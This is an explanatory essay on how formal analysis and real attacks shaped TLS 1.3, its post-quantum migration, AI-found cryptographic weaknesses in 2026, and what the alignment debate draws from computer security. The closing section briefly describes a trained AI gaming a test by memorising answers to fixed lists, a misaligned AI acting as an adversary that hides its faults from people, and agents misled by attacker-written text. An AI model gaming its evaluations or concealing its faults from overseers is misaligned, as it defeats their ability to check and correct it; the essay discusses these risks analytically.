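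Each method can catch problems that the other misses. Symbolic models treat encryption as perfect, so they cannot reveal the bias in RC4's keystream. But symbolic tools can handle many versions and types of handshake at once, which makes them better at finding attacks that combine several connections, such as Triple Handshake.

### What the analyses found

The protocol changed so quickly that many proofs were out of date within months. Dowling and colleagues therefore repeated their work several times, starting with draft 5 in 2015. *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2016) covered draft 10, and most of the same team built a new model for draft 21 a year later. Bhargavan and colleagues analysed draft 18. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues verified an implementation of the draft 19 record protocol, according to van der Merwe.

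| Study | Draft | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dowling and colleagues | 5 and 10, later the final standard | Computational, by hand | The handshake's keys are secure under standard assumptions |
| Cremers and colleagues, 2016 | 10 | Symbolic, Tamarin | Main goals hold; attack on a planned addition |
| Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017 | 18 | Symbolic, ProVerif; computational, CryptoVerif | Goals hold, including alongside TLS 1.2 in the symbolic model |
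| Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2017 | 19 | Verified program | A working record protocol, compatible with Chrome and Firefox |
| Cremers and colleagues, 2017 | 21 | Symbolic, Tamarin | Six of eight stated goals modelled and largely proved; a client may misjudge whether it is authenticated |

The best example of a flaw caught before release came from the 2016 Tamarin study. The working group planned to let a server ask for the client's certificate after the handshake, for instance when a user opened a restricted page. When Cremers and colleagues added this feature to their model, they found that a malicious server could impersonate the client to another server.

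1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each connection produces its own pre-shared key for later use.
2. Alice resumes her connection to Charlie, who resumes his with Bob and copies the random data from each connection to the other. The two handshakes now contain the same messages, except for the Finished messages, which depend on the different keys.
3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires a certificate. Bob requests one, and Charlie passes the request on to Alice. Alice signs a hash of her handshake, but the hash leaves out the Finished messages, so it also matches Charlie's handshake with Bob. Charlie forwards the signature, and Bob accepts him as Alice.

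This is very close to the Triple Handshake attack, which researchers had published two years earlier. In draft 11, the working group made the client's signature cover the Finished message as well, so Alice's signature no longer matches the other connection. Somebody had already suggested this change, but the group did not know it was essential until the team reported the attack. Another team proved draft 10 secure at about the same time without noticing the problem, presumably because the new feature was not yet officially part of the protocol. At the February 2016 workshop, Cremers and colleagues described themselves as "half-way" through the proof of the corrected design.

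Bhargavan and colleagues studied whether TLS 1.3 would stay secure on a server that also ran TLS 1.2, whereas most earlier studies had considered TLS 1.3 alone. They therefore included deliberately broken cryptography in their symbolic model. For example, the attacker could break weak Diffie-Hellman groups completely and had a decryption oracle for servers that handled RSA padding badly. This let the researchers check whether their tool rediscovered known attacks on older versions, and whether TLS 1.3 prevented those attacks. They also found two flaws in how early drafts authenticated clients that sent early data, and these findings influenced drafts 7 and 13. They produced the first machine-checked computational proof of TLS 1.3, and wrote a working implementation whose core they could translate automatically into a symbolic model.

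By 2017 the protocol had changed so much that Cremers and colleagues had to build a new model, which took about three months. Loading the model required more than 10 gigabytes of memory, and one automatically generated proof was almost a million lines long. They published a copy of the specification with notes beside the text showing which parts they had modelled and which they had left out.

They proved that client and server agree on fresh, secret keys, and that stealing one party's long-term key does not let an attacker impersonate somebody else to that party. They also found that a client can't be sure whether the server has accepted its certificate, because a server may reject the certificate without telling the client and continue the connection. For example, a server might store data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. A client that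 wrongly believes it has authenticated itself may then send confidential data, which the server writes to the log. This behavior did not violate any of the specification's stated goals, although it could easily surprise a programmer. The working group decided not to add a confirmation message and left applications to handle the problem.

### What the proofs left out

Attackers broke earlier versions of TLS even though those versions also had proofs. Bhargavan, Fournet and Kohlweiss acknowledge that their own group's analyses missed three of the attacks. In 2008 the group implemented TLS 1.0 and extracted a symbolic model from the code. ProVerif took three and a half hours to check one version with one cipher suite, and found no flaws. Marsh Ray's renegotiation attack became public the next year. The group had missed it because the model did not fully cover renegotiation. They had also analysed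 parts of the implementation with CryptoVerif, but without compression or the details of CBC, so they missed CRIME and BEAST as well.

They responded by building a larger model, which covered TLS 1.0 to 1.2 and included resumption and renegotiation. This time they learned most from the proofs that failed. They tried to prove that the existing repairs stopped an attacker from forwarding one user's login to another server, couldn't do it, and discovered the Triple Handshake attack instead. Working to get their own state machine right also led them to test other people's, which uncovered FREAK. Bhargavan and colleagues call this a "model-attack-remodel cycle". Even with formal analysis, researchers still needed attacks to find out what their models lacked.

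In 2019, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack on TLS 1.3 connections that rely on a pre-shared key set up outside TLS, such as by an administrator copying it to both machines. Normally the key proves identity because only the two machines have it. Suppose machines A and B share such a key, and each can act as either client or server.

1. A, acting as a client, tries to connect to B.
2. The attacker intercepts A's message and sends it back to A, as if another machine wanted to connect.
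3. A, now acting as a server, recognises the key and replies. The attacker returns the reply to A's client side, which also finds that the key is right.

A now has a secure connection to itself but believes it is talking to B. For example, if A tried to back up a file to B, it might receive confirmation even though B received nothing. The attacker never learns the key and can't read the data. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL. Cryptographers already knew about such reflection attacks in other protocols.

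Nadim Kobeissi, who worked on the 2017 proofs with Bhargavan and Blanchet, explained why they had missed the Selfie attack in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019). In their symbolic model, a pre-shared key worked correctly if it authenticated one of its owners, even if a client ended up talking to itself instead of the server. In their computational model, each key belonged to exactly one client and one server. This assumption would have prevented Selfie, but the TLS specification did not require it, so they had proved the security of a slightly safer protocol than the one people would use.

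Kobeissi argues that this does not discredit the proofs, because the researchers had stated what the proofs covered and had concentrated on far worse attacks, such as Logjam. He also thinks that Selfie matters little in practice, since most programs would treat data from themselves as corrupt and stop. That is probably right for browsers, which do not act as servers. It is less reassuring for the networks Drucker and Gueron had in mind, where every machine acts as both client and server. They suggested using such keys only together with certificates, or never letting a key serve more than one client and one server. Dowling and colleagues have since changed their model so that each key has a fixed client and server.

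Other omissions were deliberate. Dowling and colleagues assumed that everyone used TLS 1.3 with a single set of algorithms, and did not analyse how the two ends choose which algorithms to use. Cremers and colleagues did not model downgrades to older versions. The notes accompanying their model, *TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin*, list the error messages and the details of the record protocol as notable gaps. Vaudenay and others had found padding oracles in these parts of earlier versions. Other teams covered some of these areas, but nobody has combined all the results into one proof of the whole protocol.

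A proof about the design does not apply to a program that implements it incorrectly. Heartbleed was an error in OpenSSL's handling of memory, so a perfect proof of every version of TLS would not have made it less serious. Researchers verified some working programs, but Bhargavan, Fournet and Kohlweiss considered OpenSSL's heavily optimised code unsuitable for the same methods. Most people therefore used software that nobody had proved correct, although the protocol itself had been well analysed.

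### Analysis or experience?

The order of events suggests that experience of attacks did more than formal analysis to remove the old weaknesses. The working group already knew that compression, RSA key exchange, RC4 and the CBC suites were dangerous, and it removed them in the first few drafts, before researchers had published their analyses of TLS 1.3.

Proofs alone had not been enough to remove weak constructions from TLS. Krawczyk made the case for encrypting before authenticating in 2001, but the IETF kept the old order for the CBC suites in TLS 1.1 and 1.2. Van der Merwe observes that people who worked on TLS seemed to need a working attack before they would replace a weak construction instead of patching it. Specialists learned little new about CBC from BEAST, Lucky Thirteen and the other attacks, but the attacks convinced everyone else that compatibility was no longer worth the trouble.

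Analysis mattered more for the new parts. The flaw in client authentication, the weakness in early data and the downgrade to TLS 1.2 all arose from features or combinations that had no history of attacks in the field. Without the researchers, the working group might well have released some of these flaws and then spent years removing them, as it had with renegotiation. Fixing the client's signature between drafts required changes to a document and a few experimental programs, while fixing it after release would have required millions of clients and servers to upgrade.

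The researchers still depended on experience with earlier attacks. They knew to look for attacks across several connections because of Triple Handshake, and to include broken cryptography in their models because of Logjam and DROWN. Without such a warning, they could miss an attack already known from other protocols, as they did with Selfie.

This gives some support to the iterate-and-patch view of AI alignment, because engineers learned to design a much better protocol by watching worse ones fail. But it also shows how engineers can learn from failures at an earlier stage, when they harm nobody. Researchers could do this for TLS because the specification listed eight goals, each precise enough to express as a formula or a game. On the first-critical-try view, AI developers would also need to find the decisive faults before release, but they don't yet have a comparable definition of a safe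 system.

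## TLS 1.3 in use: deployment, post-quantum keys and weaknesses found by AI, 2018 to December 2026

The proofs of TLS 1.3 assumed an attacker who controlled the whole network, but the first practical problem came from ordinary network equipment. Companies and schools install firewalls, web filters and similar devices, called middleboxes, between their users and the internet. Many middleboxes read the unencrypted start of each handshake with software written for TLS 1.2. When Google switched on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017, school laptops in Maryland lost their connections because the schools' web filter couldn't handle it. Google then switched the draft off.

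The working group made TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. Browsers could instead have retried with TLS 1.2 after a failure, but POODLE had shown how an attacker could abuse that kind of fallback.

| Part of the handshake | What a middlebox sees | What it does in TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Version number in both hello messages | TLS 1.2 | Nothing; the real version is in an added field |
| Session ID | A client resuming an earlier session, and a server agreeing | Nothing |
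| Message announcing the switch to new keys | The same message as in TLS 1.2 | Nothing; the receiver discards it |
| Certificate, signature and Finished | Encrypted application data | Their usual jobs |

An old middlebox treats this as a resumed TLS 1.2 session, in which the server sends no certificate. The group added the last parts of the disguise in draft 22, in November 2017. In browser trials, connections then failed about as rarely as TLS 1.2 connections.

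The marker against downgrades caused similar trouble. Some companies use middleboxes to decrypt their employees' traffic, and a few of these devices copied the website's random data into their own reply to the browser. If the website supported TLS 1.3 and the middlebox didn't, the copied data contained the `DOWNGRD` marker, and a browser that followed the standard would have ended the connection. Google delayed this check in Chrome while manufacturers fixed their devices.

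Faults like these stay hidden as long as everyone sends the same familiar values. David Benjamin of Google designed a remedy called GREASE ("Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility"), which the IETF published in 2020. The browser adds meaningless numbers, which the IETF has reserved for this purpose, to the lists in its ClientHello, and varies them between connections:

```
Versions offered:        7A7A  0304  0303
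Cipher suites offered:   2A2A  1301  1302  1303
```

Here 0304 means TLS 1.3 and 0303 means TLS 1.2, while 7A7A and 2A2A mean nothing. A correct server skips the numbers it doesn't recognise. A product that rejects them fails the first time its maker tests it with Chrome, instead of years later when somebody introduces a real new option.

TLS 1.3 now protects most human web traffic. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of human connections to Cloudflare's network use keys designed to resist quantum computers. The IETF supports such keys only in TLS 1.3, so at least that share must use TLS 1.3.

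### What later attacks reached

Nobody has published a practical attack on the full TLS 1.3 handshake since its release. The Selfie attack affected only connections that rely on a pre-shared key, and the Marvin attack needed RSA key exchange, which TLS 1.3 doesn't have.

In 2020, Robert Merget and colleagues published Raccoon, an attack on ordinary Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.2. It exploits a flaw that a small change in TLS 1.3 had already fixed, though the designers probably hadn't noticed the flaw. TLS 1.2 removes any leading zeros from the shared secret before hashing it. A shorter secret can need one fewer hash block, so the server answers slightly faster, as in Lucky Thirteen.

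The attacker records a connection and then sends the server altered copies of the browser's Diffie-Hellman value. In the small example used earlier, with p = 23 and g = 5, the browser sent 17, the server's secret number was 6, and the shared secret was 12. If the server reuses its secret number, the attacker can multiply 17 by 5, divide by 23 and send the remainder, 16. The server then computes 16^6 mod 23, which is 4. This equals the old shared secret multiplied by the server's public value, 12 × 8 mod 23.

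If the attacker can tell from the timing that the new result has only one digit, nine of the 22 possible secrets remain: 1, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21. With real keys, the attacker needs many such clues and very precise measurements, so Raccoon was never easy to use. TLS 1.3 keeps the leading zeros, so the secret always has the same length and the timing reveals nothing about it.

The ALPACA attack, from 2021, does work against TLS 1.3. A certificate shows which domain a server belongs to, but not whether it is a web, mail or file server. Suppose a company uses one certificate for its website and its file server. A man-in-the-middle attacker can redirect a browser's connection from the website to the file server, and the certificate will still be valid. The browser then sends its request, including the user's cookie, to the file server, which tries to read it as a list of file commands.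 Some file servers would save the cookie where the attacker could download it.

ALPACA reports 1.4 million web servers whose traffic an attacker could redirect in this way. For about 114,000 of them, it identifies another server that would make the attack work. TLS has an optional field in which the browser names the application protocol it wants. This field stops the attack if servers refuse protocols they don't recognise, but many servers ignored the mismatch. No analysis of the handshake would have found the attack, because the handshake worked as specified.

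Programming errors also continued. In February 2025 OpenSSL fixed a flaw that could let a client continue a connection after failing to authenticate the server, though only if both used bare public keys instead of certificates, which is rare. In January 2026 it fixed twelve flaws at once, all found by the security company AISLE using AI. One let the other end of a TLS 1.3 connection make OpenSSL reserve far too much memory. Most of the twelve were minor, but their discovery was an early sign that AI would speed up the search for flaws in old, heavily reviewed code.

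### New rules and a team to check changes

The IETF published a revised specification of TLS 1.3, RFC 9846, in July 2026. It forbids programs from negotiating TLS 1.0 or 1.1 and requires them to replace each encryption key before it has encrypted too much data. The RFC Editor lists six older documents that RFC 9846 replaces, including the specification of TLS 1.2 and the 2015 repair for the Triple Handshake attack. Programs may still support TLS 1.2, but RFC 9846 sets new requirements for those that do.

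A rule published the same month should do more to reduce the use of TLS 1.2. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) requires designers of any new protocol built on TLS to make version 1.3 the default. They may also allow TLS 1.2 if deployment would otherwise be difficult. The rule does not cover DTLS, the variant for connections that can lose data, because few programs support DTLS 1.3 yet.

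Salz and Aviram accept that an expert can still configure TLS 1.2 securely, but only by disabling renegotiation or installing its repair, turning off most of the original key exchanges, and dealing with the weaknesses of the CBC suites. TLS 1.3 should be secure without this work. The working group has also stopped adding features to TLS 1.2, including protection against quantum computers, so anyone who wants that protection has to move to TLS 1.3. Earlier repairs, such as encrypt-then-MAC, came as extensions to the old versions, which let operators put off upgrading.

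Changing TLS 1.3 can also invalidate its proofs. In 2024 the working group set up a Formal Analysis Triage Team, a panel of researchers who advise whether existing proofs still cover a proposed change and, if not, what new analysis it needs. The team does not do the analysis itself. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who analyses security protocols at TU Dresden, has complained that researchers can't easily contact the team, that answers can take too long, and that other IETF groups can extend TLS without consulting it. These are sensible complaints. The original analyses were useful in large part because designers and researchers were in close contact before 2018, and a panel that mostly answers questions through the group's chairs may lose some of that contact.

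### Two key exchanges in one

A large quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman, and attackers may already be recording traffic to decrypt later. The main replacement is ML-KEM, which the US agency NIST standardised in 2024. The client creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key. The server uses it to produce a random secret and an encrypted copy, then sends back the copy, which only the client can decrypt.

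Breaking ML-KEM would mean solving a large set of equations in which every answer is off by a small random amount. If the answers were exact, you could find the unknowns with school algebra. That doesn't work with the errors, and nobody has found a fast enough method for hundreds of unknowns. Mathematicians can restate the problem as a search in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, so ML-KEM is a form of lattice cryptography.

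Most deployments combine ML-KEM with an older method in a hybrid key exchange, so an attacker has to break both. The usual combination, X25519MLKEM768, adds ML-KEM to X25519, a form of Diffie-Hellman on an elliptic curve. Each method produces a 32-byte secret. Both ends join the two together and use the result where TLS 1.3 would otherwise use the Diffie-Hellman secret alone:

```
handshake secret = Extract(early secret, ML-KEM secret + X25519 secret)
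```

The plus sign means that one secret follows the other. An attacker who breaks X25519 still doesn't know the first 32 bytes and can't compute the keys without them.

The client's ML-KEM key is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for X25519, so the ClientHello no longer fits in one network packet. When Chrome began sending these keys by default in 2024, some servers failed because they read only the first packet. GREASE had not exposed this fault because it tested unfamiliar values but not long messages.

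The case for hybrids rests on experience with SIKE, another new method. Google and Cloudflare tested it alongside X25519 in 2019. Three years later, two mathematicians broke SIKE with an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core. X25519 kept the test connections as secure as ordinary ones.

Some members of the working group also want TLS 1.3 to allow ML-KEM alone, because it needs less code and a quantum computer would make the X25519 half useless anyway. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had also recommended against hybrids, apparently to keep systems simple. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein has been the most persistent opponent. He argues that dropping X25519 saves almost nothing and removes the only protection if somebody finds a flaw in ML-KEM. The IETF has since published a hybrid standard, RFC 10024. Standalone ML-KEM was still going through the standards process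 in June 2026.

A draft by Sardar raised a further objection, that nobody had proved TLS 1.3 secure with ML-KEM. The existing symbolic proofs rely on both ends of a Diffie-Hellman exchange doing the same kind of calculation and getting the same result in either order. In ML-KEM the two ends do different calculations, so those proofs don't apply. Kobeissi's *FATT Chance* (2026) supplied a new proof by adding ML-KEM to an earlier ProVerif model of TLS. The model allows any number of simultaneous connections and an attacker who can break any cryptographic component.

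| Key exchange | Only elliptic curves broken | Only ML-KEM broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman | Exposed | Secure | Exposed |
| ML-KEM alone | Secure | Exposed | Exposed |
| Hybrid | Secure | Secure | Exposed |

When ML-KEM is the only key exchange, an attacker who breaks it can also forge the server's Finished message, unless the connection uses a secret pre-shared key. The client can then complete a handshake that no server completed. A client that reuses its ML-KEM key pair loses forward secrecy. Kobeissi also checked whether the two roles could be confused when one machine acts as both client and server, as in the Selfie attack, and found no attack caused by the differences between the roles.

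The results in the table are expected, since designers created hybrids for this purpose. It is still useful to know that running all three methods side by side causes no new problem, because such interactions have caused problems for TLS designers before. So switching from elliptic curves to a hybrid can only help. But a symbolic model can't estimate how likely anyone is to break ML-KEM, and most people who want to use it alone think a break is very unlikely.

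### A theoretical attack on lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-assisted results about lattices. Several outside cryptographers, whom Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier, published their own assessment, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group [CIRG], 2026). The most prominent result is a method a quantum computer could use to attack structured lattices, the kind ML-KEM uses. The numbers in a structured lattice follow a repeating pattern, which keeps the keys small but gives an attacker something to exploit.

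The best earlier attacks take time that grows roughly like 2^n, where n is the size of each structured block. For a fixed number of blocks, the time for Anthropic's attack grows much more slowly, more like n^(log n). Ignoring other factors, if n doubles from 256 to 512, 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512, while n^(log n), using logarithms to base 2, rises only from 2^64 to 2^81.

The other factors make the attack useless in practice. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Stronger versions also keep n at 256 and add more blocks, which makes the attack harder in a different way. Older methods are much faster against real keys, and even those are far from feasible.

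Anthropic reported no better attack without a quantum computer on any mainstream lattice system, and no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG expects somebody to improve the new attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter for real keys. It recommends continuing the move to ML-KEM, in hybrids where possible, and standardising alternatives based on different mathematics.

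### The weaknesses nobody would name

Two days later, NSA (2026) told the owners of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. NSA and other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the advice.

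On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Many people confused the two announcements because they came so close together.

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
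| Published | Full papers, 30 November | Only that they exist |
| Affects | Structured lattices, which ML-KEM uses | Unnamed algorithms in current use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Needs a quantum computer | Yes | Not stated |
| Danger now | None at real key sizes | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |

Specialists tried to work out which algorithms were affected. An NSA advisory asked operators to look for several algorithms that the agency did not approve, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, read this as a warning about curves with 256-bit numbers, namely P-256 and the curve behind X25519. He noticed that the NSA had not objected to RSA. The agency also now allowed hybrids, which he took as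 a sign of how much it wanted people to hurry. The advisory did not mention any advance in building quantum computers, so he concluded that the new attack probably runs on ordinary ones.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so the same list might have appeared without any new attack. But Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier did not know the details, and cryptographers may call an algorithm "broken" when it is merely weaker than expected.

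The next day's news made Valsorda's reading more likely. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256 keys, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Martin (2026) points out in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google gave no reason for singling out P-256. The NSA's long-standing preference for larger curves would hardly explain why Google suddenly set a deadline three months away. Still, nobody with access to the findings has publicly confirmed which algorithms they affect.

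If Valsorda is right, the X25519 half of the usual hybrid is weaker than people thought, and connections that use it now depend mainly on ML-KEM. Within a week, the public had learned of a theoretical attack, found with AI, on one half of the hybrid and possibly of a more serious attack on the other. This is a good argument for hybrids, but it also suggests that using two algorithms may give less protection than expected if AI can look for weaknesses in both at once.

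### Changing the algorithms

In April, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it would be fully protected against quantum computers by 2029. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved the target to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

The remaining work is mostly on certificates. A browser and a server can protect a connection's keys as soon as both support a hybrid key exchange. Signatures are harder because a browser trusts many certificate authorities, and an attacker who could forge the signature of one could impersonate almost any site, as the intruder at DigiNotar did with a genuine signature. New signatures give full protection only when browsers stop accepting the weak ones.

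Chrome's deadline applies to certificate authorities' keys, not websites' keys. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimates that about one in four unexpired certificates on the web depends on a P-256 authority. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, so most site owners will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal without noticing. The industry shortened certificate lifetimes mainly to limit the damage from stolen keys, but shorter lifetimes now also make it much easier to retire an algorithm.

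P-384 and RSA are only temporary replacements, because a quantum computer could break them too. Post-quantum signatures are much longer, which would slow every handshake if each certificate contained several. Google plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates, in which an authority signs a large batch of certificates once and each website proves with a few hashes that its certificate is in the batch. GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue new certificates by the end of March 2027.

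None of this contradicts the proofs of TLS 1.3, which show that the handshake is secure if its algorithms are. For many algorithms, cryptographers can also prove that an efficient attack would solve a particular mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. If someone finds a fast way to break P-256, a TLS 1.3 connection that relies on it is insecure, however carefully researchers have analysed the protocol. The proofs would still help engineers identify which part to replace, and the rest of the handshake could stay as it is.

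TLS could change quickly because its designers had made algorithms replaceable and engineers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. The replacement, ML-KEM, was already in most browsers when the AI companies found the weaknesses. This was partly luck, since the engineers had prepared for a different danger. Without ML-KEM, operators could have moved to a larger curve or to RSA, but they would have had to hope that the new attack did not also work against those.

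Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, is fairly optimistic. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attacks have always helped cryptographers build stronger systems, and that AI can now help with both attacking and building them. She favours careful disclosure but thinks that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history of TLS largely supports her view of how cryptography improves.

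Schneier was surprised at first that the NSA recommended post-quantum algorithms, because they are newer and less studied, and so might be more vulnerable to AI. He thinks the discovery is real and important, but that the most alarmed reactions are unwarranted. He notes that OpenAI has told its researchers to stop working on cryptography. He expects this to help for only a few months, until freely available models catch up.

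The secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the public has to rely on hints because the experts who know the details have promised not to reveal them. NIST said on 3 December that it was confident in its post-quantum standards and would publish a faster timetable for withdrawing older standards, but it named no algorithms. A rushed upgrade can also break important systems. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a first look at the findings.

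Withholding the method gives operators time to upgrade before criminals can use it. Researchers never managed this for more than a few months with the older attacks on TLS. But withholding the method also leaves operators unable to judge which systems to fix first, and it can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. Valsorda warns that attackers may be able to decrypt connections protected only by P-256 or X25519 much sooner than anyone expected.

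Some equipment will not get the new algorithms. NSA warns that many devices check their own software with signature keys fixed in hardware, and that these keys may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase. It advises buyers to insist on enough memory and processing power for future algorithms, and expects that some owners will have to replace their hardware.

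## What the alignment debate takes from computer security

People have compared AI alignment with computer security for well over a decade, but they usually mean security in general and seldom mention TLS. Wei Dai, who in 2002 described the test that BEAST later used, comes closest. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Wei Dai (2012) recalls writing the cryptography library Crypto++ partly in the hope that better security would protect people from hostile AI. He lost that hope after noticing that even OpenSSL, which exists to provide security, had flaws in both its design and its code.

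Dai was answering Nick Szabo, another pioneer of digital money, who thought that talk of an AI's goals was hopelessly vague and that only questions about security were worth asking. Szabo drew an analogy with encryption. If certain mathematical functions are as hard to reverse as they seem, no computer can break good encryption, however intelligent its software. If engineers could protect computers from malicious software equally well, that software's intelligence and goals wouldn't matter.

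Dai replied that attackers have the advantage in every kind of security except cryptography. He also thought that nobody could fully define security without referring to goals. For example, an AI might talk someone out of their goals with a convincing but mistaken argument. It would not have broken into anything, so you could call this an attack only if you knew what the person really wanted. If Dai is right about cryptography, TLS is an unusually favourable example, because cryptography is the one field of security where defenders tend to win.

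Szabo answered that law was worth studying too, because millions of people had tested it against real conflicts for more than a millennium. That is an argument for trial and error. Another commenter pointed out that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong.

### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, thinks alignment needs a way of thinking that good security engineers have and most programmers lack. He calls it the "security mindset", a term he takes from Bruce Schneier, and explains it through an imaginary conversation in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017).

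Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input. There are roughly 10^2400 possible inputs, and perhaps 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, reaching a bad one would take about 10^2291 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But somebody who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input directly. Bleichenbacher did this in his attack on RSA padding, which involved sending a server a million carefully altered copies of the same message, something no ordinary browser would have done.

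Yudkowsky calls it ordinary paranoia when a programmer imagines attacks and blocks each of them. A programmer who worries that someone might steal a file of passwords could encrypt the file, then hide the key, then encrypt the key. A programmer with the security mindset looks for a design that needs fewer assumptions. The site can store only a hash of each password and check a login by hashing what the user types, so a thief who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords.

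OpenSSL's patches for Vaudenay's padding attack were ordinary paranoia in this sense, whereas encrypting before computing the MAC would have shown the security mindset.

People with a security mindset also consider harmless-looking faults worth fixing, because an attacker may combine them. The BEAST demonstration stole a browser cookie by combining two such faults. One was a flaw in Java that let a malicious page send requests to another site. Thai Duong explains in a post on his blog, vnhacker (2011), that this flaw alone could not reveal cookies already stored in the browser. The other was the predictable starting values in TLS 1.0, which had seemed harmless for years.

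Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. A rare fault is far more dangerous when something is searching for it than when it can occur only by chance.
2. A capable AI searches for ways to achieve its goal, including ways its developers never imagined.
3. Developers can't block what they haven't imagined.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI's safety should not depend on its developers having thought of everything. For instance, they might worry that an AI could improve itself very quickly overnight. He thinks they should make the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves more, rather than guess how fast it could improve. He would also let it use only methods that people have approved, because a list of forbidden methods will always be incomplete.

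Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 per cent, objected in 2023 that intuitions from computer security transfer poorly to machine learning, which he considers a strange field with its own rules. He argued that few people would recommend a security mindset for raising children, even though child-rearing is the one case where we know how a general intelligence acquires good values.

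Pope also argued that a 99 per cent success rate means different things in the two fields. A defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to whatever still works. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time does not get worse with use, because the training process has no attacker adapting to it.

Pope also argued that people who are good at breaking software are not necessarily experts on alignment. His reason was that people in security can usually agree whether somebody has broken a system, while alignment researchers publish worrying results and then disagree about whether they reveal serious faults.

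But Pope's objection to the pessimists' lessons from security, that machine learning is different, applies equally to the encouraging lessons optimists draw from TLS. When Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt a session, it was clear that the session was no longer secret. AI developers will learn much less from deploying a system if they can't tell whether it has failed. Pope is fairly consistent here, since his optimism rests mainly on how machine learning and human learning work.

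### Whether alignment has an adversary

TLS engineers had opponents who wanted to read other people's messages. Pope argued that someone training an AI to have good values usually has no such opponent. Users may try to trick the finished system into misbehaving, but the system is not trying to trick itself. He accepted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argued that developers should aim to avoid creating one, and that the possibility of failure does not make today's training adversarial.

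Yudkowsky had already answered this in 2017, when he wrote that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. A search can find a loophole without any hostility or intent to deceive. Suppose developers train an AI to write sorting programs and score each program on ten fixed lists. A program that can sort any list gets full marks, but so does one that recognises the ten lists and prints stored answers. Training may settle on either, because the score measures only performance on those ten lists and the developers wanted a program that could sort any list.

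A commenter similarly replied to Pope that the training process may not be thinking about how to defeat the developers, but the AI it produces might be, so the developers need to think carefully about what they will train it to do before they begin.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, adds in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that outside attackers will matter more as AI systems act on people's behalf. A chatbot deals mainly with its user, and a hostile user can at worst extract some harmful information that is often available elsewhere. An AI agent that reads websites and messages from strangers may be reading text written by an attacker.

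| What finds the faults | Does it adapt to get round a defence? | Counterpart in TLS |
|---|---|---|
| People attacking an AI in use | Yes | Criminals, spies and researchers |
| Training that rewards high scores | No, but it may find loopholes in the scoring | None |
| An AI with aims of its own | Yes, if it is capable enough | None |

Pope is right about the middle row. The comparison with TLS attackers is misleading there because a training process does not study a safety method and plan a way around it. The comparison is much closer in the last row, but there the system itself would be the attacker and, unlike OpenSSL, could try to stop people from finding its faults.

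In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah agrees that people would need security against a powerful AI that was working against them, but he argues that developers can avoid that situation. He thinks it would be odd to build such an AI and then try to contain it. In his view, developers should try to make AI systems that want to do what people want. If they can't, they could limit the systems' power or not build them at all. Security against a hostile and far more powerful AI should be the last resort.

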